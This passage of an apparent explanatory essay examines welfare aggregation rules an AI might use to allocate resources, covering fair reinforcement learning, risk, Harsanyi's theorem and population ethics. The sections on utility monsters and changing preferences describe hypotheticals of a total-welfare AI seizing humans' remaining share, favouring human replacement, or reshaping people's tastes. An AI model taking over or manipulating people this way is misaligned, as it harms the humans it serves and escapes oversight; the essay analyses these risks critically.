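Headcounts and shortfalls are easier to estimate than one might expect. The share of people with enough is an average of ones and zeros, so a sample of 10,000 people is enough to estimate it to within 2 percentage points, with the same confidence as for average welfare. The two-step rule's tie-break would almost never apply, because it needs an exact tie and two estimates are almost never exactly equal. A developer who favors maximin could instead maximize the average welfare of the worst-off 1%, since a sample of 10,000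 would include about 100 of them.

Berdoz and Wattenhofer doubt that their aligned policies could be a primary tool for social decisions, because the AI would be maximizing "a dubious approximation of social welfare". They also assume that people's preferences never change and that people can assess an entire state of society.

Their fallback is to filter the actions of some other decision-maker, such as a policy built on a language model. The filter blocks any action unless the AI can verify, with high probability, that society could still reach an acceptable level of long-run welfare afterwards. This requires much less than finding the best action. But with a poor world model the AI can verify very few actions, and if the model is poor enough, the filter would block all of them. Doing nothing is safe only if the current state is tolerable and stays that way.

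### Learning to allocate over time

Berdoz and Wattenhofer apply the welfare rule at each moment and then add up the results. A developer might prefer to apply it to each person's total over time, which can rank policies differently. Suppose one policy gives two people utilities of (9, 1) today and (1, 9) tomorrow, while another gives them (4, 4) on both days. Under maximin applied day by day, the steady policy scores 8 and the alternating policy scores 2. Under maximin applied to the totals, the steady policy still scores 8, but the alternating policy scores 10. The utilitarian rule gives the alternating policy 20 and the steady policy 16 either way, because the order of adding across people and days doesn't matter.

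This is why reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards by trial and error, fits the utilitarian rule so well. Standard methods give the system one number after each step and train it to maximize the sum. For a utilitarian system, that number is everyone's combined gain, and Kim and colleagues note that any fixed weighting of people also reduces to this case. But the minimum of people's totals is not a sum of rewards for each step. *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) explains that the field's main techniques can't be used directly with such nonlinear rules, because they build up the value of a long plan from the values of its parts.

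A nonlinear rule can also make the best action depend on the past. If one item is left to give to Ana or Ben, maximin gives it to Ben when Ana has received 3 points so far and Ben 1, and to Ana when the totals are reversed. A system that sees only the item and the two people cannot choose correctly. *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* (Siddique, Li and colleagues, 2026) solves this by adding everyone's accumulated reward to what the system observes. This makes the problem much larger. If each total can take 100 values, tracking the totals of three people multiplies the number of situations by a million, so the system has to rely on a neural network's approximations.

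Siddique and colleagues use this idea to adjust an already trained system. They leave the original policy unchanged and train a second network, QFair, to estimate how each action would affect a welfare function. The adjusted system multiplies the original probability of each action by a factor based on that estimate. In their experiments, this improved fairness substantially while largely preserving performance on the original task. Their welfare function is a sum weighted by rank, like the one that approximates leximin. *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also uses this function and notes that its concavity makes the problem easier to solve.

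The problem remains computationally hard even when the algorithm tracks the totals. *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves that finding a policy that comes arbitrarily close to the best Nash product is NP-hard, even when every action has a predictable result. The proof uses a case in which one item arrives at each step and the action determines who gets it. An algorithm that could always learn a near-perfect policy would therefore also solve the allocation problem for indivisible goods.

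As with leximin lotteries, the problem becomes easier if the rule applies to expected totals. Each person's expected total is a linear function of how often the system takes each action in each situation, so maximizing a concave welfare function over those frequencies is a convex program. Kim and colleagues describe this program as a sequential version of Eisenberg–Gale. Their method, FairDICE, learns from a fixed set of recorded experience, so it doesn't need to experiment on people.

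Kim and colleagues tested FairDICE in a small simulated building with three goals, each benefiting a different party, using 300 recordings of random behaviour. The utilitarian version headed for the nearest goal, while the Nash version divided its visits almost equally among the three. The Nash version's total return was about 5% lower, but it scored 0.996 on an index where 1 means perfect equality, compared with 0.5 for the utilitarian version.

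At the optimum, the Nash version in effect weights each party by one divided by its expected total. Kim and colleagues show that an ordinary utilitarian system given those weights can still fail, for the same reason as with the ten-unit block. Several policies may tie under the right weights, and maximizing the weighted sum does not favor the fair one.

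## Choosing when outcomes are uncertain

The lottery over the ten-unit block gave Ana and Ben the same expected welfare, but the draw was certain to leave them unequal. An AI rarely knows exactly what its choices will produce, so it needs a rule for judging risky options as well as final distributions.

In a new example, option A gives Ana and Ben a welfare of 4.5 each. Under option B, a fair coin toss gives them either (1, 9) or (9, 1), so each person's expected welfare is 5. An *ex ante* rule calculates each person's expected welfare and applies the social welfare function to those expectations. An *ex post* rule applies the function to each possible distribution, then averages the scores, weighted by probability.

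Under the rule that adds up square roots of welfare, the ex ante version chooses B, because two people at 5 score 4.47 and two people at 4.5 score 4.24. The ex post version chooses A, because B scores 1 + 3 = 4 whichever way the coin lands. The other families can split in the same way:

| Rule | Ex ante choice | Ex post choice |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | B | B |
| Prioritarian, square root | B | A |
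| Leximin | B | A |
| Total shortfall, threshold 5 | B | A |
| Headcount, threshold 5 | B | B |

The utilitarian rule always gives the same answer both ways, because adding across people and averaging across outcomes can happen in either order.

### Harsanyi's theorem

Harsanyi's aggregation theorem of 1955 turns this agreement into an argument for adding. It has three premises, which Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, states in terms of what is better for each person and better overall:

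- The overall ranking of risky options obeys the axioms of expected utility theory.
- For each person, the ranking of options by how good they are for that person obeys the same axioms.
- *Ex ante Pareto*: an option that is at least as good for everyone is at least as good overall, and if it is also better for someone, it is better overall.

The axioms require a complete ranking without cycles. They also require that adding the same chance of a third option to two others does not change which is better, and that a small enough chance of a bad outcome never cancels a definite improvement. A ranking that satisfies the axioms works as if each outcome had a number, its utility, and options were ranked by their probability-weighted average utility. The theorem concludes that an outcome's overall utility is a weighted sum of its utilities for the individuals.

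Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, explain where the sum comes from. Suppose there is one prize for Ana and another for Ben. In one coin toss, heads gives both people their prizes and tails gives neither a prize. In another, heads gives only Ana her prize and tails gives only Ben his. Each person has a 50% chance of their prize in either toss, so by ex ante Pareto the tosses are equally good. Since the overall ranking follows average utility, "both" and "neither" must have the same average as "only Ana" and "only Ben". If "neither" has a value of 0, the value of "both" is the value of "only Ana" plus the value of "only Ben".

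The sum has weights because each person's utility scale has an arbitrary unit. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk remove the weights with a version of anonymity, which makes everyone's utility the same function of their welfare. Sen had also objected that the weights might change whenever people's preferences did. In *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*, Mongin (1994) answers this objection with a version of the theorem in which one set of weights holds for every combination of preferences, but this version also assumes Arrow's independence condition.

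### Is utility the same as welfare?

Sen and the economist John Weymark raised a more serious objection. The numbers added up in Harsanyi's theorem are derived from rankings of gambles, and nothing in the theorem shows that they are proportional to welfare, which is what utilitarianism adds up. In *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, Weymark (2005) argues that the theorem relies on a theory of utility that is only ordinal, while its utilitarian conclusion needs cardinal utility.

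If everyone's utility is the square root of their welfare, Harsanyi's sum is the same as the prioritarian square-root rule. That rule's choice of A then also satisfies ex ante Pareto, because each person's expected utility is 2.12 from a certain 4.5 but only 2 from an even chance of 1 or 9. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2016) report Sen's conclusion that Harsanyi's result was "primarily a representation theorem".

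To reach utilitarianism, Harsanyi also needs Bernoulli's hypothesis, that one option is at least as good for a person as another exactly when it gives them at least as much expected welfare. It implies that taking a fair double-or-nothing bet on all of one's welfare is just as good as refusing it, which Gustafsson and Kowalczyk admit is implausible at first sight. They suggest an indirect defence, that with anonymity the theorem implies that everyone has the same attitude to risk, and risk neutrality stands out because it is symmetrical. This defence is weak, since some degree of caution could also be right for everybody.

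Greaves defends Harsanyi differently, by denying that "welfare" had a definite scale before decision theory supplied one. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk repeat her analogy of boxes in a warehouse. We can tell which box is bigger by trying to get them through the door, but "twice the size" could refer to the sides, the faces or the volume. If the size of a welfare gain is similarly ambiguous, Harsanyi can define it in terms of gambles, and the objection is only about words. Mongin, by contrast, thinks we can infer strengths of preference from utilities only by adding a normative claim.

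For a developer, the answer depends on where the AI's welfare numbers come from. If they come from judgments about gambles, expected welfare measures people's prospects by construction, and a prioritarian rule violates one of Harsanyi's premises. If they come from another source, such as surveys, the theorem requires only that the AI's aversion to inequality match the degree of caution that is good for each person. The rest of this section assumes that expected welfare measures how good a prospect is for someone.

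### Diamond's coin

The economist Peter Diamond objected to the first premise, that the overall ranking should obey expected utility theory. *Assessing risky social situations* (Fleurbaey, 2009) presents the objection with a prize that leaves its winner at 4 and the other person at 0. One option gives the prize to Ann outright, and the other tosses a coin between Ann and Bob. Diamond thought the toss was better because it gives both of them a chance. But if (4, 0) and (0, 4) are equally good, they have the same utility, and so does any lottery between them. An expected-utility maximizer therefore has no reason to toss the coin. An ex ante square-root rule ranks the toss higher, because the toss gives each person an expected 2, which scores 2.83 in total, while (4, 0) scores only 2.

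The philosopher John Broome replied that fairness can be part of people's welfare. If losing a fair draw is better than never having had a chance, the toss might leave the loser at 0.5 rather than 0, and an expected-utility maximizer would prefer the toss. This answers Diamond, but the AI then has to know how an outcome came about before it can judge how well off people are, and part of the appeal of an end-state rule was that it didn't need this history.

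### Ex ante rules over time

Suppose the AI tosses the coin and Ann wins. If it can toss again before handing over the prize, an ex ante rule favours a second toss for the same reason it favoured the first. It would favour another toss after every result, so nobody would ever get the prize.

The same thing happens with A and B. The ex ante square-root rule chooses B, but once the coin has landed, the outcome is certain and scores 4. If A is still available, the AI then switches to it, because A scores 4.24. Both people end at 4.5, although each could have expected 5 if the AI had stuck to B. If switching takes 0.1 from each person, the AI still switches, and both end at 4.4, worse off than if it had chosen A at the start.

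Fleurbaey reports an answer from Larry Epstein and Uzi Segal, who let decisions depend on the past. The AI calculates expectations at one relevant time, then abides by the result of the coin toss. But someone has to choose that time, and choosing an earlier one could make earlier luck count too. The approach also requires the AI to leave Ana at 1 and Ben at 9 when it could put both at 4.5, which is strange for a prioritarian rule.

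Fleurbaey also objects to ex ante rules for a reason that does not depend on later choices. Imagine that climate change will either harm the tropics and benefit the far north and south, or do the reverse. The social welfare function ranks both resulting distributions far below the one without climate change. Yet if nobody's expected welfare falls, an ex ante rule using that function treats climate change as harmless. Fleurbaey excludes this by requiring *dominance*, under which an option that is sure to turn out better than another is better even before the outcome is known. An adviser who shared the AI's values and knew the future would choose that option whatever the future was, so the AI already knows what the advice would be.

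Ex post rules satisfy dominance but violate ex ante Pareto, since they select A even though both Ana and Ben expect more from B. Fleurbaey argues that this unanimity carries little weight because it rests on ignorance. The AI knows that B will leave one person at 1 and the other at 9, but not who will get which. Whoever will end up at 1 would prefer A if they knew.

### The case for ex post priority

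Adler and colleagues show which axioms lead to the ex post prioritarian rule. With πₛ as the probability of state s and wᵢₛ as person i's welfare in that state, the rule adds up πₛ × g(wᵢₛ) over all people and states, where g is strictly concave. For three or more people, it is the only kind of rule that satisfies five conditions. Strong Pareto and Pigou–Dalton apply to options without risk, and continuity applies to all options. The other two are about risk:

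- *Social expected utility*: some score for final distributions exists such that the better option is always the one with the higher expected score.
- *Prospect independence of the unconcerned*: the ranking of two options does not depend on people who face the same prospect in both.

Anonymity follows from the five conditions, so it need not be assumed separately. The conditions for riskless options lead to a sum of transformed welfare, as they did in the earlier sections. Social expected utility would still allow the AI to apply a further curve to that sum, making it more or less cautious about the total. The independence condition rules this out, because with a curve the AI's willingness to let one person take a risk would depend on how well off everyone else was.

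Adler and colleagues defend independence by arguing that today's policies should not change if archaeologists find new evidence that Cleopatra had a miserable life. A weaker condition, covering only unaffected people whose welfare is certain, would not be enough for the theorem. It would also leave out most dead people, because planners are uncertain how well their lives went.

When people share a risk, the ex post prioritarian rule is more cautious than their own interests warrant. Suppose option S puts both Ana and Ben at 9 if the coin lands heads and both at 1 if it lands tails. Both expect 5, and no inequality can result. The square-root rule still ranks A higher, by 4.24 to 4. Fleurbaey's argument about ignorance doesn't justify this ranking, because S is not sure to produce a loser.

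### A one-in-a-million shortfall

Adler and colleagues extend the two-step sufficientarian rule to risk. Their version first compares expected transformed shortfalls below the threshold and, if these are equal, compares expected transformed gains above it. This preserves absolute priority, so no gain above the threshold can make up for a larger expected shortfall below it.

Suppose the threshold is 5 and the AI acts for a million people. Option C puts everyone at 5 for certain. Option D puts everyone at 100, except for a one-in-a-million chance that one person ends at 4. Without a transformation, the expected shortfall is 0 under C and 0.000001 under D, so the rule selects C. It would still select C if D put everyone else at a billion, or if the chance were one in a trillion. Even the person at risk has about twenty times as much expected welfare under D.

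No expected-utility maximizer that satisfies strong Pareto can always choose this way. Under strong Pareto, putting everyone at 100 is better than leaving them at 5, so the first outcome must have a higher score. The gain then outweighs a small enough chance of the bad outcome, whereas under absolute priority no chance is small enough. Adler and colleagues prove, without using small probabilities, that strong Pareto, social expected utility and absolute priority are incompatible. They hold one person just below the threshold and raise everyone else from 1 point above it to 2. The rest of the proof is like the one that rules out a score for leximin.

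No rule can satisfy all the desired axioms, and the "upper-limit" rule gives up strong Pareto above the threshold. It considers only the expected total of transformed shortfalls, which it minimizes. Adler and colleagues prove that only rules of this kind satisfy social expected utility, absolute priority, continuity, anonymity, independence of the unconcerned, and strong Pareto below the threshold. An AI can also average headcounts over outcomes, but that rule is not continuous.

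The upper-limit rule solves the mathematical problem, but it also chooses C over D. If the risk in D disappeared, the rule would rank everyone being at 5 and everyone being at 100 equally. The two-step rule would then choose D. But almost any real option carries some chance that somebody will fall below the threshold, so exact ties are very rare and the two-step rule nearly always makes the same choice as the upper-limit rule.

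Applying the threshold to expected welfare would keep the AI from choosing C, since everyone in D expects far more than 5. But option B would also meet the threshold, because Ana and Ben each have an expected welfare of 5, even though one of them is certain to end at 1. A developer might do better to give shortfalls a large but finite weight. If a point below the threshold counts 1,000 times as much as a point above it, the risk in D lowers the expected score by the equivalent of 0.001 points, and the AI accepts it. This rule gives up absolute priority, but it is continuous, satisfies strong Pareto and maximizes an expected score.

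### Fleurbaey's criterion

Fleurbaey looks for a rule that takes inequality into account, satisfies dominance and is consistent with people's expectations when they all face the same risk. For each possible outcome, he calculates the equally distributed equivalent, which is the level that would be just as good as that outcome's distribution if everyone had it. He then averages these levels, weighted by probability.

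With square roots, (1, 9) is as good as (4, 4), so B is worth 4. Option A is worth 4.5, and option S is worth 5, the average of 9 and 1. The criterion therefore ranks S, the gamble that cannot create inequality, above A, and ranks A above B, the gamble that is sure to create it.

In the proof, dominance allows the AI to replace each possible distribution with an equal one at its equivalent level. Everyone then faces the same risk, so Pareto for equal risks requires choosing the option with the higher expected level. Given continuity, the ranking of riskless distributions therefore determines how to rank any two options.

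Maximin values a distribution as if everyone were at its lowest level, so the AI chooses the option with the highest expected minimum, which is 5 for S, 4.5 for A and 1 for B. A rule based only on the worst possible outcome would instead reject S. Under leximin, the AI compares the expected lowest level, then, if those are equal, the expected second-lowest level, and so on, regardless of who occupies each position in each outcome. Fleurbaey shows that this is the only rule that satisfies dominance, anonymity, a version of Hammond equity for risky options, and Pareto in cases where people keep the same relative positions in every outcome.

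A drawback of this rule is that the welfare of unaffected people can change the decision. Suppose Ana can have a welfare of 4.5 for certain or an even chance of 1 or 9, and Ben's welfare is the same either way. If Ben is at 1, the square-root version ranks the gamble higher, by 2.5 to 2.44. If Ben is at 9, it ranks the certain option higher, by 6.56 to 6.5. Ben's welfare would count in this way even if he had died long ago. In a large population, the rule also loses much of its advantage over the ex post prioritarian one. With three or more unaffected people at 1, it ranks the gamble below the certain option, although Ana expects to gain from the gamble and it affects nobody else.

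Fleurbaey proves that no inequality-averse rule can avoid this while satisfying dominance. Suppose Ana and Ben both start at 5. Giving Ana alone a 50-50 gamble between 9.01 and 1.01 raises her expectation slightly and leaves Ben at 5, so it should be an improvement. Giving both of them a shared 50-50 gamble between 6.99 and 2.99 lowers each expectation to 4.99, so it should be worse than the start. Ana's solo gamble should therefore be better than the shared one. But if the gambles succeed, the solo one gives (9.01, 5) and the shared one (6.99, 6.99); if they fail, the results are (1.01, 5) and (2.99, 2.99). In both cases the equal distribution totals only 0.03 less and the square-root rule prefers it, so dominance favours the shared gamble. Fleurbaey shows that respecting such solo gambles, together with dominance, leads to a weighted utilitarian sum, which strengthens Harsanyi's result.

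Adler and colleagues add that Fleurbaey's criterion is less respectful of individuals than it appears. Options B and S differ only in whether Ben gets his 9 on heads or tails, so Ben and Ana each have the same prospects under both. The ex post prioritarian rule ranks the two equally, but Fleurbaey's criterion ranks S higher. Some people would prefer B, because S might leave everyone at 1. Fleurbaey thinks this fear of catastrophe comes from concern for later generations, whose welfare should already be counted.

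### What an expected-utility maximizer can apply

An expected-utility maximizer needs a single score for each final distribution so that it can average the scores over the possible outcomes. In the table, "shared risks" shows whether the rule follows people's expected welfare when everyone faces the same risk, and "unaffected people" shows whether it can ignore those whose prospects do not change.

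| Rule | Single expected score? | Respects shared risks? | Ignores unaffected people? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ex ante prioritarian | No | Yes | Yes |
| Ex post prioritarian | Yes | No | Yes |
| Fleurbaey's criterion with square roots | Yes | Yes | No |
| Expected minimum | Yes | Yes | No |
| Ex post leximin | No | Yes | No |
| Two-step sufficientarian | No | No | Yes |
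| Upper-limit sufficientarian | Yes | No | Yes |
| Expected headcount | Yes | No | Yes |

An AI can still use the rules marked "No" in the first column. It can apply an ex ante rule by optimizing over lotteries, as the algorithms for citizens' assemblies do, and the two-step rule or leximin by comparing several expectations in order. But a developer who trains a system to maximize one expected reward cannot reproduce these rules exactly by choosing a score for each outcome.

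## Hard optimization when the welfare numbers are right

Ten units are too few to show the extreme results a rule can produce. A more powerful AI could engage in hard optimization, searching far more options and bringing about far larger gains, until it reached implications of its rule that never come up in ordinary decisions. Suppose such an AI has 1,000 units to allocate and measures welfare perfectly, so that any bad result comes from the rule itself.

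| Rule | Welfare with 10 units | Welfare with 1,000 units | Total with 1,000 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | (1, 4, 28) | (1, 4, 2008) | 2,013 |
| Sufficientarian, threshold 5 | (5, 5, 10) | (5, 5, 1990) | 2,000 |
| Prioritarian, γ = 1 | (3.33, 6.67, 13.33) | (168, 337, 673) | 1,178 |
| Prioritarian, γ = 2 | (4.53, 6.41, 9.06) | (229, 324, 458) | 1,010 |
| Kolm–Pollak, κ ≈ 0.231 | (4, 7, 10) | (287, 290, 293) | 870 |
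| Leximin | (5.33, 5.33, 8) | (289, 289, 289) | 866 |

With a large budget, the sufficientarian rule becomes the utilitarian rule with a floor. Bringing Ana and Ben up to 5 lowers total welfare by 13 points under either budget. That loss is 39% of the utilitarian total when the budget is 10 units and less than 1% when it is 1,000.

The Kolm–Pollak rule, by contrast, becomes more egalitarian as the budget grows. With 1,000 units it is almost leximin, because the 3-point gaps it leaves between people are small relative to a level of 290. A developer who chose κ by looking at small budgets would get a far more egalitarian system than they expected at large ones.

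### Utility monsters

At 2,008, Cal is a mild case of Nozick's utility monster. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, argue that real utility monsters may become possible. They call a being a "super-beneficiary" if it is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into well-being, and they think conscious software could qualify in several ways. It might think thousands of times faster than a human, and so experience thousands of years in one calendar year. It would need no food or housing, and boredom need not limit its pleasures. If the energy that sustains one human for a month could sustain ten digital minds for a year, the same energy would support 120 times as much life.

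Shulman and Bostrom add that most reasonable moral views are vulnerable to such beings to some degree. How much depends on the rule, as raising Cal's conversion rate from 2 to 2,000 shows:

| Rule | Cal's units at a rate of 2 | Cal's units at a rate of 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Sufficientarian, threshold 5 | 991 | 991 |
| Prioritarian, γ = 0.5 | 573 | 1,000 |
| Prioritarian, γ = 1 | 333 | 335 |
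| Prioritarian, γ = 2 | 225 | 9 |
| Leximin | 140 | 0.16 |

In the Atkinson family, a more efficient person receives a larger share of a large budget when γ is below 1 and a smaller share when γ is above 1.

This protects Ana and Ben from one monster but not from a large population. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* lists rapid copying among the ways digital minds could become super-beneficiaries. A forum post, *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, objects that this confuses individuals who gain more with groups that are merely larger. To see the effect of group size alone, suppose there are 998 copies of Cal, each with the original conversion rate of 2. The logarithmic rule then gives Ana 3 units, Ben 1 and the copies 996. Even leximin gives the copies 976 units, and everyone ends at about 10 instead of 289. Shulman and Bostrom describe the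 same problem for a universal basic income. If digital minds multiplied quickly and had an equal claim, each share would fall below what a human needs to live.

Shulman and Bostrom suggest a compromise in which super-beneficiaries get 99.99% of resources and humans get 0.01%. Humans could still be much richer than they are today, because digital minds would create so much wealth. A utilitarian would give up only a ten-thousandth of the possible total, which would be worth doing to avoid even a slightly greater than one-in-10,000 chance of getting almost nothing. But once an AI that maximizes total welfare is in control, it can increase the total by taking the humans' 0.01% as well. Shulman and Bostrom recognise that such an arrangement is harder to keep stable than to describe. One of their suggestions is to create a large majority of digital minds that want to uphold it.

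In *Suicidal Compassion*, Hendrycks (2026) doubts that anyone could control the outcome so precisely, and argues that utilitarians at AI companies endanger humanity even if none of them wants extinction. If the public voted to keep humans in charge of society, a utilitarian who thought this would deprive future AIs of an enormous amount of welfare might be tempted to release AIs capable of taking over, despite some risk of human extinction. Hendrycks cites Andrew Critch's estimate that about 10% of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because they expect AIs to be morally superior. In *The Profoundly Dangerous Intersection of AI Welfare and Utilitarian Ethics*, Torres (2026) warns that granting AI systems moral standing could become a pretext for putting human needs second.

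A utilitarian can answer that nobody knows whether AIs have welfare, or whether it would be positive. An AI that escaped human control might pursue goals unrelated to anyone's welfare. Extinction is also permanent, while a surviving humanity could create happy digital minds later. These are good reasons for utilitarians to be cautious now, but they depend on our ignorance. If the welfare numbers were right and the total were larger without humans, the utilitarian rule would favour replacing humans. So Hendrycks's argument is strong against making total welfare the final objective of a very powerful AI. It is weaker as a prediction about the people at AI companies, since one researcher's estimate and a list of social ties are little evidence of what they would do.

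Hendrycks prefers a theory called Eigenism, which gives up anonymity because it weights each person's welfare by how closely connected they are to whoever is doing the caring. An AI has no family, so a developer would have to decide whose connections count, and using the owner's would favour the owner's friends.

### When the worst-off person is hard to help

Now return to 10 units and suppose that Ana's illness gets worse, cutting her conversion rate from 0.5 to 0.01.

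| Rule | Units to Ana | Welfare distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 0 | (1, 4, 28) |
| Prioritarian, γ = 1 | 0 | (1, 9, 18) |
| Prioritarian, γ = 2 | 0.79 | (1.01, 10.08, 14.25) |
| Sufficientarian, threshold 5 | 9 | (1.09, 5, 8) |
| Leximin | 10 | (1.1, 4, 8) |

Leximin gives all ten units to Ana, which raises her welfare from 1 to 1.1, although the same units would have raised Cal's by 20 points. The shortfall rule gives one unit to Ben and the other nine to Ana, whose welfare rises by 0.09.

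Kenneth Arrow raised this kind of objection to maximin in 1973. Some medical procedures might barely keep people alive but cost so much that they reduced everyone else to poverty, and maximin would seem to require them. In 1975, Harsanyi imagined two patients with pneumonia and enough antibiotic for only one. One patient is otherwise healthy. The other is dying of cancer and would gain only a few months, but maximin favours the cancer patient, who is worse off. Rawls had already said that he did not intend maximin for small-scale decisions, such as how a doctor treats patients. That may answer the objections to his own principle, but they still apply to an AI that uses leximin to allocate drugs.

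With a larger budget of 1,000 units, leximin still gives Ana 992, and everyone ends at a welfare of 10.9. The sufficientarian rule stops giving to Ana after 400 units, when she reaches the threshold of 5, and the final welfare levels are (5, 5, 1206). A threshold therefore limits how much the rule gives one person, but only if that person can reach it.

The logarithmic rule starts giving Ana units once the budget passes 192, because by then Ben and Cal are so well off that further gains to them count for very little. With a budget of 1,000 units, it gives her 269, which brings her to 3.7.

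### Small inequalities and very large gains

Many people who find leximin too extreme want to give the worse off moderate priority instead. Nebel and Stefánsson's *Calibration Dilemmas in the Ethics of Distribution* shows that priority that looks moderate in small choices can be extreme in large ones. Suppose Ann and Bob can have welfare levels of (50, 50) or (49.1, 51). The unequal option's total is only 0.1 higher, so choosing equality seems reasonable. But a prioritarian who makes the same choice at every level of welfare must also prefer (50, 50) to putting one person at 42 and the other at any level, even a trillion.

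The reason is easier to see if the small loss is half a point instead of 0.9. Suppose that, at every level, losing half a point outweighs gaining one. The point from 100 to 101 is then worth less than the half-point just below 100. The point from 101 to 102 is worth less than the half-point just below 101, which is worth at most half the point from 100 to 101 because g is concave. In the same way, each further point is worth less than half the one before. Since 1 + ½ + ¼ + … never exceeds 2, all the points above 100 are together worth less than twice the half-point just below 100. Because g is concave, the full point from 99 to 100 is worth at least that much, so losing it outweighs any gain, however large.

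A prioritarian might count a loss of 0.75 as outweighing a gain of 1 at every welfare level up to 100, but let totals decide above that. Even then, the rule must prefer everyone at 75 to half the people at 55 and half at 1.67 million.

In ordinary decisions nobody can gain a million points, so a developer might not notice the problem until a powerful AI found such an option. Choosing γ by asking people about small trade-offs would be especially risky. An Atkinson rule prefers (50, 50) to (49.1, 51) only if γ is above about 5.6, and at that value it also refuses to lower one person from 50 to 42, however much the other gains. With γ = 2, the rule accepts the small inequality but would still never halve the welfare of one of two equally well-off people, however much the other gained. With γ = 1, a large enough gain to one person always outweighs the other's loss.

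Rules that weight people by rank have a similar problem. Suppose there are 10,000 people and each person's weight is 0.9 times that of the next worse-off person. Nebel and Stefánsson calculate that this rule would keep everyone equal rather than take 2 points from each person in half the population and give each person in the other half about 10²²⁹ points. The better-off half counts for almost nothing, because its weights are 0.9⁵⁰⁰⁰ times those of the worse-off half. The Gini weights avoid this result, but in a large population they give neighbouring ranks nearly the same weight, except at the very top. The rule would reject a small inequality between the two best-off people and accept the same inequality between two people near the bottom.

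A third kind of rule takes average welfare and subtracts some multiple of the standard deviation. Nebel and Stefánsson give a four-person example in which this rule also goes wrong, but only if the multiple is greater than 1. With a multiple that large, the rule already violates Pareto, so the example is no problem for someone who uses a smaller one.

Nebel and Stefánsson find every way of escaping the dilemmas unpalatable, though they see some support for the utilitarian rule. They also argue that the dilemmas are a problem for the usual utilitarian explanation of why unequal wealth is bad. For an AI, giving up the preference about small inequalities seems the least bad choice. Letting Ann lose 0.9 so that Bob can gain 1 is at most a small mistake, while refusing a million points for half the population would be a very large one.

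### Changing what people want

If welfare is the satisfaction of preferences, an AI can raise it by making people easier to satisfy. Shulman and Bostrom point out that a digital mind could have a preference that takes almost no resources to satisfy, such as a preference that someone press a particular red button at least once. An AI able to change human tastes could give Ana preferences that are similarly easy to satisfy.

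Suppose the AI can raise Ana's original conversion rate from 0.5 to 10 by making her content with simpler things. With 10 units, leximin then brings all three people to 11.3, instead of (5.33, 5.33, 8). Every rule in the four families ranks the new distribution above the old one, because everyone is better off. Ana might be horrified by the plan beforehand, but that doesn't lower her score if the numbers describe how satisfied she is afterwards.

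A developer could require that people endorse their own preferences, but an AI that can change what Ana wants can presumably change what she endorses. Judging each change by her earlier preferences would protect her better, but it would also count against education she would later be glad of. It would not help with new minds, who have no earlier preferences.

### Changing who exists

An AI that affects births or creates digital minds also changes how many people there are. The axioms so far apply only to comparisons between lists of the same length, so a developer has to decide how to extend the rule.

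Ranking populations of different sizes by their minimum or average welfare can go badly wrong. The starting distribution (1, 4, 8) has a minimum of 1 and an average of 4.33. Ana's death would leave (4, 8), raising the minimum to 4 and the average to 6, so an AI that scored only the living would count it as an improvement. Scoring the lifetime welfare of everyone who ever lives fixes this, because killing Ana would lower her number without removing it from the list. But the AI could still raise the minimum or the average by preventing good lives. Bossert, Cato and Kamaga (2025) note in *Population ethics with thresholds* that averaging counts against adding anyone slightly below the average, however high the average is. It also counts in favour of adding anyone slightly above the average, however low the average is. If everyone were at −100, creating someone at −99 would count as an improvement.

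Maximizing total welfare causes a different problem when the AI can create people. Suppose it has 1,000 units, and each new person reaches a welfare of 0.5 on a tenth of a unit. That yields 5 points per unit, more than the 2 from giving to Cal, so the utilitarian rule creates 10,000 people whose lives are barely worth living and leaves Ana, Ben and Cal where they started. The total is 5,013, compared with 2,013 if Cal received everything. Parfit called this kind of result the Repugnant Conclusion.

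Giving priority to the worse off can make a rule favor large populations with very low welfare even more strongly. Under the square-root rule, 1,001 people at 0.01 outweigh ten people at 100, while the utilitarian rule would require more than 100,000 of them. Other Atkinson rules have different problems. With γ = 2, each person's score is −1/w, where w is their welfare, so adding anyone, however happy, lowers the total. With γ = 1, the score is negative below a welfare of 1 and positive above it, so the choice of unit determines whether adding a person counts as an improvement.

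The two-step sufficientarian rule becomes biased against adding people. With the threshold at 5, a new person at 4.9 adds to the shortfall, and no amount of welfare above the threshold can make up for that. The rule therefore ranks having no future people above having a billion at 100 and one at 4.9.

Critical-level utilitarianism scores a population by adding up each person's welfare minus a fixed level. If that level is 5, each of the 10,000 people at 0.5 lowers the score by 4.5, so the AI doesn't create them. But adding 100 people at 4 lowers the score by 100, while adding one person at −50 lowers it by 55. The rule therefore ranks creating the one person in torment above creating the 100 people at 4, which philosophers call the Sadistic Conclusion.

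Bossert and colleagues propose a rule that ranks one population above another of a different size only if its critical-level score is higher by a sufficient margin, which can grow with the difference in size. For example, a critical level of 5 with a margin of 5 per extra person is equivalent to requiring a higher score at every critical level from 0 to 10. The rule then no longer ranks the person in torment above the 100 people at 4, or the 10,000 barely good lives above 2,000 points for Cal. But like Cato's range of thresholds, it leaves both choices unranked.

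### A case against complete rankings

Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, argues that AI systems making high-stakes decisions about people's lives should leave room for this kind of indecision. The argument relies on theorems by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius, which show that no complete ranking of populations can satisfy several conditions that each seem hard to reject. The simplest theorem that Eckersley discusses can be illustrated with four populations:

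- A: a group of people at 100
- A+: the same people at 101, plus a much larger group at 1
- B: as many people as in A+, all at 2
- C: as many people as in B, all at 3

A+ seems no worse than A, since everyone in A gains and the extra people have lives worth living. If the extra group is large enough, B seems at least as good as A+, because B is perfectly equal and most people are better off. C is better than B because everyone gains. But A seems at least as good as C, since no number of barely good lives should outweigh a population of excellent ones. Together, these judgments make the ranking circular. Under total utilitarianism the last judgment is false, and under rules that rank populations by average or minimum welfare the first is false, so neither approach produces the circle.

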